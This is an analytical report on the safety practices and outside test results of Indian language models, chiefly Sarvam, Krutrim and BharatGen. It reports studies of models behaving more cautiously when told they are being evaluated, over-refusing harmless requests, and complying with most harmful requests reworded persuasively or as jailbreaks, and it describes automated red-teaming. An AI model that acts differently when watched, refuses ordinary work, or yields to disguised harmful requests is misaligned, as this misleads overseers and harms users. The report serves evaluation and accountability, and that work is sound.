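To limit dangerous output, developers should make sure their training data contains no child sexual abuse material, no intimate images shared without consent, and no information on developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is sensible because a model can't easily reproduce material it wasn't trained on. But no company can guarantee it across trillions of tokens, and much of the chemistry in an ordinary textbook has both harmless and harmful uses. In practice, a developer can filter out the worst material and estimate how much remains.

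At the testing stage, Nasscom tells developers to stress-test a model for unintended harms, such as unfair treatment of a particular group, and to red-team it for security and ethical weaknesses. It also wants a "kill switch" or similar mechanism so that people keep ultimate control. The tools it suggests come from Meta, Microsoft and the American research organisation MITRE. A developer would still have to write its own tests for, say, caste abuse in Marathi. Nasscom says developers should record the results for internal assessors or outside auditors, and should also publish documentation of their safety and security tests, for example in a model card, which records a model's purpose, limitations and test results.

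The Playbook covers the risk of unexplainable outputs only in its guide for discriminative models, although Nasscom had stressed in 2023 that developers should make generative AI's outputs explainable. Nasscom gives no reason for the omission. It may have accepted that nobody can yet reliably explain why a large language model produced a particular answer.

The guide advises developers to release a model in phases, starting with a small group of users. Afterwards, they should monitor the model, collect incident reports, handle complaints, and work out whether they can return to an earlier version. They should also decide which uses to forbid and publish the model's known limitations. Shekhar and Mithal cite the policies of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as those of Sarvam and Krutrim, as examples of guidance on safe use.

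The two Indian examples are limited in scope. Sarvam AI's *Terms of Use* are a contract under Indian law between Axonwise Private Limited and the individuals and organisations that use Sarvam's services. The Krutrim link now leads to terms for the cloud business. Krutrim's *Terms and Conditions* make customers solely responsible for the content of websites they publish through the company's hosting service.

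In the preface, Shekhar and Mithal say that the Playbook is voluntary, that developers should not read any of its prompts rigidly, and that it does not assign responsibility among the companies involved. If a bank's chatbot gave a customer disastrous advice, the bank and the developer of the underlying model could each hold the other responsible without contradicting the Playbook.

The preface also includes two exceptions. Prompts about monitoring may not apply to open-source models, because the developer can't see what others do with them. Prompts about local language, culture and law may not apply to models with very broad uses. Sarvam could fairly rely on the open-source exception for downloaded copies of its models, but not for its own API and chatbot, where it handles every request. The exception for broad uses is a poor fit for Indian developers, because they market their models largely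 on how well the models handle Indian languages.

Companies have little reason to follow the Playbook beyond reputation and preparing for later regulation. CeRAI, a research centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras, has suggested stronger incentives for voluntary frameworks in general. The government could, for instance, make adopting one a condition of public contracts and IndiaAI Mission funding.

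### Checking Sarvam's 105B model against five prompts

Anyone can use the Playbook as a checklist for a real release. The table compares five prompts from the generative-model guide with Sarvam AI's release post and its developer documentation, *Sarvam-105B*. "Unknown" means that these documents don't settle the matter.

| Prompt, in brief | What Sarvam has published | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Define and document the model's purpose | Recommended uses, including reasoning, coding and long documents, and the languages it handles | Met |
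| Keep abuse material and weapons information out of the training data | A description of quality filtering, with no mention of this material | Unknown |
| Red-team the model and document the results | A statement that automated red-teaming supplied examples for safety training, without results | Partly met |
| Publish known limitations and guidance on safe use | One technical limitation, plus general terms of use | Partly met |
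| Work out, and document, whether the model can be rolled back | Notice of a change of weights, with nothing about reversing it | Unknown |

Sarvam gets only partial credit for red-teaming because it used the exercise to collect difficult prompts for training. The release post doesn't describe separate testing of the finished model.

The only limitation Sarvam AI warns about is that the model's reasoning can use up a user's token allowance before it gives an answer. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the outside tester Artificial Analysis, reported in April that both models had high hallucination rates relative to their accuracy because they tried to answer many questions they should have declined. The 105B scored −60 on a test that penalises wrong answers. This weakness is more serious than the token problem, and a hospital or bank considering the model would need to know about it.

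That score may be out of date, because Sarvam has since replaced the weights. Requests to the 105B now go to a version called Sarvam-105B-1711, and customers did not have to change any code. The documentation still gives the same scores as the original release post on several tests of mathematics, web search and tool use, so it is unclear whether Sarvam reran those tests on the new version. A customer that assessed the model in spring may now be using a different one. But because Sarvam can swap weights this easily, it could probably reverse a bad update on its own servers within hours.

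Sarvam released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, with no list of forbidden uses. Meta's Llama 3, by contrast, came with an acceptable-use policy, which Shekhar and Mithal recommend as an example. Such a policy gives the developer grounds to act against a company that openly misuses the model, though it won't stop a determined criminal.

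Sarvam AI may have done more than it has published. The company summarizes its security, privacy and AI safety controls on its compliance page and says it releases most of its reports under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Prospective customers should therefore ask for the red-teaming results and the data-filtering procedure before signing a contract, though journalists and researchers are less likely to see them.

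### What four developers pledged in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) names Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as participants. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the foreign participants. Neither report mentions Krutrim, ZenteiQ or Chariot.

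The companies made two voluntary pledges. The first is to analyse how people use their systems and publish the findings as anonymised totals, so that governments can see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to work with governments and local groups on tests for languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly. The companies keep "flexibility" over which tools and methods they use, and the reports include no deadline or minimum number of languages.

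The usage pledge is mainly about economics. Sarvam could fulfil it by reporting what share of calls on its customer-service platform concern loans or deliveries. That would help a labour ministry, but it would not show how often people try to use Sarvam's voice cloning for fraud. It would also leave out everyone who runs a downloaded copy of Sarvam's models.

The language pledge is more relevant to safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Odia, and a company that tests only in English won't detect this. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the pledge a "massive step forward" but warns that companies could treat it as a formality. It points out that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing test, and that translated tests often leave out the questions people need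 to ask. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a health test written for Western users and translated into Hindi may barely cover it. The paper calls for companies to involve local experts, allow independent testing and regularly publish detailed results.

Sarvam published one relevant test about two weeks after the summit, when it released its models. The company translated 110 English prompts on general conversation, science, mathematics and coding into 22 Indian languages. It tested each language in its own script and in Latin letters, which many Indians use when texting. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam's 105B model won 90 per cent of its comparisons on average.

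This test covers far more languages than most, and Sarvam released the prompts so that others can check its work. That partly fulfils the pledge. But the company started from English prompts, the practice Bhatia and colleagues criticise. It also didn't score whether answers were safe, so a model could do very well while giving fluent instructions for poisoning someone.

Bhatia and colleagues wrote only two months after the summit and did not score individual companies on either pledge. Anyone assessing one of the four Indian signatories should ask the company for its published usage figures and test results in each language in which it sells products.

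Critics at the summit objected mostly to what the pledges left out. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on severe AI risks, who said that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors" with great urgency. The official outcome included none of these subjects. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for binding rules, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

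The omissions reflect a change in the summits. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 with a focus on the existential risks of advanced AI, which had shifted to AI's real-world effects by the New Delhi summit. This was a reasonable correction for countries whose languages the leading companies had neglected. It also meant that Indian developers could sign the New Delhi summit's main commitments for companies without promising anything about dangerous capabilities.

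### Commitments on dangerous capabilities

The earlier Seoul summit dealt with those capabilities directly. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and more joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish how they would assess and manage severe risks. The UK government explained at the time that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently.

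A company normally keeps this promise by publishing a frontier safety policy. The policy names dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and explains how the company will test for them. It then states which safeguards must be in place before the company can release a model with those abilities.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that tests AI systems, showed 20 signatories in December 2025, including companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, but none from India. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 developers worldwide that had published such a policy by then, none of them Indian. An Indian company could have published one in 2026, but Sarvam does not appear to have done so. For the smaller developers, METR's count is the main evidence.

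Lacking a policy counts against a developer only to the extent that these policies work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all 12 and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored only 54 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies had published fuller policies, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Even so, a weak policy gives outsiders some basis for holding a company to account.

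METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a lighter template for developers well behind the leaders, for whom a full policy of this kind might seem excessive. The company runs simple tests and treats a model as safe from catastrophic misuse if it scores below set levels. Once a model reaches those levels, the company has to test it more thoroughly and add safeguards. METR suggests the leading models of early 2024 as one possible reference point.

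Sarvam's 105B would not clearly pass on those terms. It scored 78.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of early 2024, scored about 50. On a hard test of using a computer's command line, a skill that matters for hacking, Artificial Analysis gave the 105B 1.5 per cent and a Chinese model of similar size 20.5 per cent. The quick tests would therefore probably clear it on cyberattacks, but Sarvam would need to look more closely at chemistry and biology. METR's date is only an example, and a company could defend a later one because stronger models are now free to download, but it would have to put the argument in writing.

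### How much computing the 105B model took

Regulators sometimes use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, as a rough early sign of how dangerous the model might be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce severe risks, test the model against attack and report serious incidents. India has no such threshold, but the European one helps show the scale of Indian models.

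Compute can be estimated from published figures. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The 105B is a "mixture of experts", which means that it sends each token through only a small part of the network. Vultr's *Sarvam 105b*, a hosting company's documentation, puts the active part at about 10.3 billion parameters, and Artificial Analysis gives a similar figure. Sarvam trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

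6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

This figure is about 7 per cent of the European threshold. It excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but those stages would have needed more than 12 times as much computing as pre-training to reach the threshold. Even if every token had passed through all 105 billion parameters, the total would have been about 7.6 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. Soket's EKA-1, with 26.3 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens, is also well below it, having taken at most about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in pre-training.

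The estimate supports the view that Indian models don't yet belong in the most dangerous category, but compute is a crude measure. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of compute, as the 105B's science score suggests. Sarvam also plans much larger models. A model with four times as many active parameters, trained on four times as many tokens, would take 16 times the compute and pass the threshold.

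### What Sarvam's founders say about severe risk

Sarvam's leaders talk about severe risk mostly as a threat from other people's AI. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar told a media event on 26 September 2026 that the immediate danger was use by "rogue players" and that AI was "a weapon system now". According to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*, he said that India needed its own "defence layer" and that everyone, from government to start-ups, had to take cybersecurity seriously. He also warned that things could go wrong without regulation, but he wanted India to speed up its work on AI.

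These views fit together if the main danger comes from abroad. Attackers will use the best models they can get from any country, so if India slowed down, it would face the same attacks with weaker tools. His co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned in November against dependence on foreign models, Business Standard reported, and that warning supports the same conclusion. Both arguments also suit a company that sells Indian models, which is a reason to examine them carefully but doesn't make them wrong.

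The weak point is that a defensive tool can also be used to attack. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix will also find them for a thief. Free Press Journal reports that Sarvam has identified cybersecurity as an area for further model development, and so far the company has let anyone download its main language models. If it released a strong cybersecurity model for download too, the rogue players Kumar described could use it. A safety policy would require Sarvam to decide, before training such a model, at what level of capability it would keep the weights private.

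## Examining how the models are trained and tested for safety

Sarvam and Krutrim have both described how they train their models to handle harmful requests. But neither the benchmark tables in Sarvam's release post for its 30B and 105B models nor those in Krutrim's model card show how often the models refuse such requests. Some evidence comes from university researchers who tested Sarvam-M, which the company released in 2025. It refused about four in five openly harmful requests. When another group reworded harmful requests to sound more reasonable, Sarvam-M complied with about seven in ten.

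### Sarvam's safety fine-tuning

Sarvam AI built the safety fine-tuning dataset for its 30B and 105B models around an organised list of types of harm. The company says the dataset covers standard and India-specific risks, but does not list the categories. Outside researchers' test sets suggest what the India-specific part should include, such as fake fraud alerts about UPI (the national payment system), ways to get past Aadhaar checks, and incitement between religious communities.

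A taxonomy stops a team from training only on the dangers that English-language datasets already cover. It can't help with harms that nobody thought to list, and it doesn't ensure that each listed harm has many examples or appears in every language. Sarvam's account of this stage doesn't give the split between English and Indian languages.

Sarvam also wrote an internal model specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave, inspired by the "constitutions" that leading AI companies have published for their own models. A specification settles hard cases in advance so that the people or programs writing example answers don't contradict each other. For example, a question about how forgers produce fake Aadhaar cards could come from a bank training its clerks or from a forger, so the specification should tell the writers how much detail to give. Because Sarvam keeps the document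 internal, an outsider who gets a strange refusal can't tell whether the model has failed or has done what Sarvam wanted. The same problem arises with political questions.

Sarvam then added jailbreak-style prompts, which disguise a harmful request or pressure the model to answer it. It found these through automated red-teaming. Usually, one program writes many attacks, another judges the model's answers, and the developer keeps the attacks that worked. This takes little human labor and directs training at the model's actual weaknesses. But it mostly finds attacks similar to those its designers had in mind. It also works poorly in languages the attacking model writes poorly, so a search that works well in Hindi might barely test the model in Odia.

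Finally, Sarvam paired the prompts with safe answers that follow its policy and trained the models to reproduce those answers. With enough examples, a model usually extends the pattern to new requests. However, training only on good answers gives the model no examples of bad answers marked as bad. If the dataset also contains too few harmless questions that look dangerous, the model may learn to refuse any request with an alarming word in it, such as a farmer's question about how to store pesticide.

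Sarvam's safety training process is sensible and fairly standard. Sarvam's account of it doesn't include the size of the safety dataset or the models' failure rates before and after the training, so it doesn't show how well the method worked.

### What Sarvam rewarded in reinforcement learning

After the safety training, Sarvam AI trained the same parameters further with reinforcement learning. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, science, web search and the use of software tools. The company rewarded correct answers and working code, and its written criteria also covered formatting, structure and overall quality. It made further adjustments to favour structured reasoning, short answers and correct tool use. Sarvam AI doesn't list safety among the rewards. "Overall quality" could include it if harmful answers score lower, but the company doesn't define the term.

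Developers often add a penalty at this stage to keep the model close to its earlier version:

score to maximise = reward − β × distance from the earlier model

The distance, called KL divergence, measures how far the model's predictions have moved from its earlier ones. The number β sets how much this distance adds to the penalty. Sarvam left the penalty out because it counteracts the reward, and without it the model can change more as it improves at mathematics or code. But nothing else in the method Sarvam describes is meant to preserve the earlier safety training. The refusals may have survived anyway, since none of the listed tasks rewards a harmful answer. Sarvam could check by running the same harmful prompts before and after this stage.

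Rewarding correct answers can also encourage guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive no reward, a model does best by always answering. Sarvam doesn't explain how it scored a model that declined to answer, but a reward of this kind would be consistent with the high hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis found in both models.

Sarvam's benchmark tables cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning, and "agentic" work, meaning tasks that take several steps. A separate language test covers Indian languages. The tables include no measures of refusals, toxic output, bias or resistance to jailbreaks. One agentic test, Tau2, bears on reliability because it measures whether a model completes long tasks. The 105B scored 68.3, the best result in its group. The 30B, which runs Samvaad, scored 45.7, against 79.5 for the best rival in its table. A company can make a customer-service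 system more dependable by limiting what it may do, but a bank or telecom firm considering Samvaad should ask for results on its own tasks.

### Krutrim's safety training

Krutrim's first model had 7 billion parameters and powered the chatbot the company opened to the public in 2024. *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) lists "safety around sensitive topics" among the kinds of task in the model's instruction tuning. The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), with about 20,000 examples on safety topics.

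DPO requires pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and it measures both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. Krutrim's model therefore also learned from examples of what not to write, unlike a model that only imitates safe answers. The frozen copy restrains training in a similar way to the penalty that Sarvam left out, and Krutrim set the strength of that restraint, again called β, to 0.1. Krutrim also had to keep a balanced mix of languages in the data, because the model otherwise began to lose other language abilities. A developer that does its safety training mostly in English could run into the same problem.

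Kallappa and colleagues report no safety benchmark scores, but they do report on false statements before and after further training. After basic instruction tuning, the model gave false information in response to about 33 per cent of factual questions. It also went along with the error in about 14 per cent of trick questions and questions with a false premise. Krutrim then trained it to answer strictly from supplied sources, point out mistakes in questions, and decline when the sources held no answer. Staff marked the answers that the launch version, the later version and two unnamed search-based chatbots gave to a set of real users' questions.

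| System | Correct | Wrong | Remainder, mostly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim at launch | 68.7% | 18.9% | 12.4% |
| Krutrim, later version | 79.1% | 7.5% | 13.4% |
| First rival | 80.9% | 19.2% | about 0% |
| Second rival | 77.4% | 6.1% | 16.4% |

The last column is 100 minus the sum of the first two. It hardly changed between Krutrim's versions, while wrong answers fell by more than half, so the model improved mainly by getting more questions right rather than by avoiding them. This is useful evidence, though Krutrim's own team marked the answers and the paper doesn't give the number of questions.

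Krutrim's first model also wrongly told users that other AI labs had built it. Krutrim attributed this to AI-written text in its web data and to the model's limited capacity for alignment, meaning training to behave as its makers want. If 7 billion parameters were too few for this training, the models of 2 and 5 billion parameters that ZenteiQ has designed for phones deserve a careful check. But Krutrim's first model had much less training than current ones, and newer small models may do better.

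Krutrim based its second model, which powers the Kruti assistant, on the design of Mistral-NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. It included safety in the fine-tuning and used DPO again, this time to improve helpfulness, safety and reasoning. In the model card, Krutrim describes "extensive post-training" to deal with toxic and biased material from the internet. It also warns that the model may still amplify biases, produce toxic answers, give wrong information or reply in the wrong language, and advises human oversight when people use the model for decisions in sensitive areas.

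These warnings are fair, but a buyer can't tell from them how often the model goes wrong. None of the card's 30 rows of benchmark results covers harmful requests, toxicity or bias. The closest is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Krutrim-2 scored 0.59, compared with 0.49 for Krutrim's first model and 0.54 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version of NeMo.

### BharatGen and the releases of November 2026

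BharatGen has focused on pre-training, aiming to build in India's diversity at that stage instead of leaving it to later alignment. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) presents a small Hindi and English model that the consortium trained from scratch. Indian-language text made up a quarter of its training data, and the team adapted the tokeniser, the software that splits text into smaller units for the model, to Indian word structure. The tests named in the paper cover question answering, reasoning in mixed languages and "socio-linguistic robustness".

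Better data can make a model less likely to apply foreign assumptions to Indian life, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse to write a phishing message. Anyone assessing a BharatGen model therefore needs to ask about refusal training separately.

The news coverage of Soket's EKA-1, ZenteiQ's Dhīr models and Chariot-1, all from November 2026, describes their size, languages, efficiency and offline use, which is too little to judge their safety training. Sarvam-105B-1711, the replacement for the original 105B, also dates from that month, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks model releases. Sarvam may have repeated the safety training, improved it or left it alone, so a customer should ask for results on that exact version.

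### How often Sarvam-M refuses plain requests

Sarvam made Sarvam-M by taking an open 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral and training it further for Indian languages. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M*, the company used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with rewards that software could check. Sarvam trained its later 30B and 105B models from scratch, so results for Sarvam-M can't be treated as scores for its current products.

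The most careful of these tests comes from the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models behave better when told they are being tested. The researchers gave Sarvam-M and three other open models 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, with a short note before each request. The plainest note described the model only as a helpful assistant, while the most explicit one added that this was a formal safety evaluation and that reviewers were scoring its answers. Another AI model, which couldn't see the note or the name of the model that had answered, marked each answer as a refusal or not, counting answers that offered only a safe alternative as refusals.

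The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused. The columns for Indian languages average the results for all five.

| Model | English, plain note | Indian languages, plain note | English, told of a test | Indian languages, told of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 79.1% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Google's Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% | 83.1% | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 68.4% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
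| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% | 69.4% | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Sarvam-M's refusal rate was fairly consistent across languages, as one would hope from a company that specialises in Indian languages. It fell by only about three percentage points between English and the Indian languages, while Qwen3-32B's fell by more than 12. But Sarvam-M still complied with about one in five openly harmful requests.

When Sarvam-M was told it was being tested, its refusals in Indian languages also rose by 11 points, so an official or company that announces a safety test in the prompt will get a flattering result. A note about logging answers to improve the service had no significant effect, but refusals rose when the note said a safety team would review the answers. The model was therefore responding to the mention of safety, not simply to being watched. Garg and colleagues treat this as a form of evaluation awareness.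 But a note about recording unsafe answers as failures is close to an instruction to be careful, and a model that follows it may have no hidden tendency to behave better during tests.

Sarvam-M's refusal rate for harmless requests also almost doubled across the six languages, from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent, and it reached 15 per cent in Bengali. Garg and colleagues conclude that the model became more cautious in general but not much better at identifying harmful requests.

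Two features of the study may make Sarvam-M look safer than it is. The harmful requests came from IndicAlign, a public collection for fine-tuning Indian-language models, and Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar is among its authors. If Sarvam-M was trained on those requests, it would refuse them more reliably than unfamiliar ones, but the study doesn't show whether it was. The Telugu figures are also uncertain because a native speaker disagreed with the AI judge on 68 of 320 answers. In all 68, the judge had recorded a refusal where the speaker saw compliance. Four prompts accounted for most of the disagreements. Agreement was much higher in the other Indian languages, although the reviewers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own.

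### What happens when the request sounds reasonable

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested how five open models respond to harmful questions worded persuasively. The team took 300 questions in ten categories, had an AI model reword each one in six persuasive styles, and translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, which made 7,200 prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5, and the team counted a 4 or 5 as compliance.

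| Model | Parameters | Complied | Clearly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 77.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 4 billion | 73.9% | 13.9% |
| Sarvam-M | 24 billion | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat | 10 billion | 38.9% | 38.9% |

Sarvam-M's compliance ranged from 67.3 per cent in Punjabi to 74.7 per cent in Bengali. It is three to six times the size of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and refused outright more often, but it complied about as often as they did. Nanda's much lower average is misleading because its makers trained it mainly on Hindi and English, and it complied 68.3 per cent of the time in Hindi. Its low rates in Bengali and Punjabi may partly reflect answers too weak to count as useful help.

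A low score can therefore mean that a model is safe or that it writes the language badly. Mondal and colleagues explored this with Punjabi prompts about illegal activity. When they told a model to reply in English regardless of the prompt's language, compliance rose from 68.9 to 82.2 per cent. As Indian developers make their models more fluent in smaller languages, harmful answers in those languages will become more useful too, unless safety training improves as well.

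Some of the ten categories, such as political lobbying and personal financial advice, cover things that company policies restrict but many people wouldn't call dangerous. These categories don't explain the high totals, because compliance averaged over the five models was also between about 67 and 81 per cent for physical harm and illegal activity, depending on the language. Hate speech had the lowest rates, at 50 per cent or less in every language, perhaps because it is easier to recognise from the words alone.

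Gemini, the AI judge, found compliance somewhat more often than human reviewers did, in 73 per cent of 400 answers from a mixture of the models compared with 67 per cent. Lowering Sarvam-M's figure by the same amount would still leave it at about 64 per cent. Larger models also complied, though less often. On the physical-harm prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini complied 46.1 per cent of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 46.8 per cent.

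Compliance was 20 per cent in Garg and colleagues' tests and 70 per cent in these, but the two teams used different questions and different definitions of a refusal, so the effect of rewording may be larger or smaller than that 50-point difference. Mondal and colleagues didn't report a comparison between plain and persuasive wording for Sarvam-M. For three of the other models, they found that persuasive wording raised compliance by 39 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 32 for Gemma3-4B and 11 for Llama-3.1-8B. Even without the Sarvam-M comparison, a high refusal rate on plain requests is not enough to show that a model is hard to misuse.

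This is also the most relevant result for judging Sarvam's later safety work. Automated red-teaming is meant to find prompts like these, and Sarvam reports using it for its 30B and 105B models. If it worked, those models should do much better than Sarvam-M on the same 7,200 prompts. The researchers restrict access to the full set to prevent misuse, but Sarvam could request it.

### Two results to treat with caution

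Sarvam-M did better in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests that runs on a public platform from Britain's AI safety institute. It refused all the harmful requests in Indian languages and resisted 80 per cent of jailbreaks spread over three turns of conversation. It also got full marks on questions about India's digital public services, where a model should refuse to help someone fake an Aadhaar check but still explain how to enrol. This last test is well designed and relevant to Sarvam, whose customers include the Aadhaar authority.

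But each of these scores comes from only five questions. A model that refuses 79 per cent of harmful requests, as Sarvam-M did in the study by Garg and colleagues, would still refuse five in a row about 31 per cent of the time (0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31), so a model that fails about one time in five could still get a perfect score. The paper that reports these scores calls them preliminary and recommends at least 50 questions per test. Its summary also gives Sarvam-M and Google's Gemma 2 27B a tied overall fairness score of 80 per cent, but its results table has Sarvam-M at 76.6 and Gemma at 83.1.

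MeitY does not appear to have confirmed that this work is its own. The title page lists the ministry as the author, which would make this a government test of an Indian model, but the code is on a personal GitHub account. A company therefore shouldn't present the scores as an official result.

Sarvam has a much worse result in *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages with more than 45,000 prompts and gave Sarvam 1 Base a jailbreak success rate of 96 per cent. This figure also needs careful reading, because the prompts behind it contained harmless tasks, built from Wikipedia passages, inside wording typical of jailbreaks. A model "failed" if it did the task, so the test measures whether suspicious wording makes a model stop. A user might reasonably prefer a model that carries on and summarises the passage.

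Sarvam 1 was also a base model from 2024, without the later training that teaches a model to refuse. It gave a validly formatted answer less than a fifth of the time, and the test counts badly formatted answers as abstentions, which makes the 96 per cent hard to understand. On requests that were harmful, the detector found unsafe material in 39 per cent of Sarvam 1's answers, compared with 2 per cent or less for the other models. This result is a more meaningful warning against letting the public use a base model, but it doesn't show how the models that Sarvam sells now behave.

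Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that across all 12 models, the success rate fell from about 76 per cent in native scripts to 42 per cent when the same text appeared in Latin letters. Any Indian developer that tests only one script will therefore get a misleading picture of the other.

### Caste and religious bias

Bias needs a different kind of test because it usually shows up as a pattern across answers rather than in one outrageous answer. *Inspect India Evals* adapts a well-known American method. The model reads a short passage about two people from different groups and then answers a question that the passage doesn't settle. For example, the passage might mention a Brahmin and a Dalit who both work at a school, and the question might be which of them works as the cleaner. The right answer is that there is no way to know, and a model that names the Dalit is relying on a stereotype. A second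 version of the passage includes the answer, to distinguish prejudice from poor reading.

Sarvam-M scored 60 per cent on this test and Gemma 2 27B scored 100 per cent. Each model answered only five questions, so they differed by two answers. The result gives Sarvam a reason to run a proper test, but it doesn't show that Sarvam's model is more biased than Google's.

A larger study, *FairI Tales* (2025), found a consistent bias against Dalits and Chamars across the language models it examined, and a clear bias in favour of Brahmins and other higher castes. Tribal communities and people from Bihar, Jharkhand and the north-east also fared badly. Less expectedly, the models tended to be negative about the major religions and positive about smaller groups such as Buddhists and Jains. These results are averages across models, so they show which biases a developer should look for, but not how biased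 a particular Indian model is.

*AMBEDKAR* (2025) tested several models, including OpenHathi 7B, an early Hindi model from Sarvam. The researchers removed a word from a sentence and checked which caste or community the model put in its place. One model filled the gap in a sentence about "unclean" work with "Chamar". The researchers then changed the method for selecting words as the models generate text, without retraining the models, and report that this reduced caste bias across different types of model. If the approach holds up, a company could add it to a model it already runs. It wouldn't help with downloaded copies, because their users control how words are selected.

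Developers have published little of their own to compare with this. In their paper on Krutrim's first model, Kallappa and colleagues write that it "is unbiased and does not favour one religion or caste", but the sentence is a caption to an illustration of the chatbot's cultural sensitivity. Supporting such a claim would take hundreds of paired questions. Krutrim's later model card, which warns that the second model may amplify biases, is more believable.

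### How open weights change the question

Sarvam and Krutrim have both published model weights, so users can train a downloaded copy to stop refusing requests. A published refusal rate therefore describes only the model as the developer released it. The rate still matters a great deal, because most businesses will use the model as released, and most people who try a harmful request will give up or go elsewhere after a refusal. The risk from someone with the skill and patience to retrain the model depends on how much it could help them once it stops refusing, and on whether other free models already help as much.

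The 105B seems to add little general ability beyond that of existing open models. In Sarvam's own comparison with other companies' open models of similar size, it scored between Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (77.2) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (80.1) on GPQA Diamond, a science test. On repairing real software faults, it trailed GPT-OSS-120B by about 6 points and GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, by about 13. Someone looking for help with chemistry or hacking in English could already download a model about as good.

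The 105B won most of its comparisons in Sarvam's own test of Indian languages, which included many languages that other developers have neglected. A fraudster who wants convincing messages in Odia, or a party worker who wants to stir up hatred in Assamese, may get more help from Sarvam's model than from any other free one. Sarvam's release therefore probably adds more to the risk of local fraud and incitement than to the risk of a catastrophe, which is a good reason to test for fraud and incitement in each language before publishing the weights.

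The same ability is also the best argument for releasing the models. A clinic or a state government can run one on its own computers, in languages that foreign companies serve badly, without sending patients' or citizens' details to anyone else. When Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M, it described regular releases as a way to build a sovereign AI ecosystem in India. It promised to share detailed technical findings and asked for feedback and collaborators.

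Open weights also make outside testing much easier. Garg and colleagues, Mondal and colleagues, and *Inspect India Evals* could all test Sarvam-M without asking the company's permission, and Sarvam couldn't quietly change the model during the tests. Krutrim also published its second model's weights, but no comparable outside safety test of a Krutrim or BharatGen model seems to have appeared.

Repeating the basic part of the Pilani study on Sarvam's 105B model would be fairly simple. It would take 2,394 answers, one for each of the 399 requests in each of the six languages. The requests and the researchers' code are public, and the model's weights are free to download, so anyone with suitable hardware could do it without waiting for Sarvam.

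## Judging what is documented when a model launches

Few buyers will test a model with thousands of prompts before choosing it, so most rely on what the developer publishes at launch, which may be a model card, a technical report, a blog post or only a press statement. Since 2024, Indian developers have published more about how they build their models and how well the models score. They have published much less about how often the models produce harmful output.

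### What a useful launch document contains

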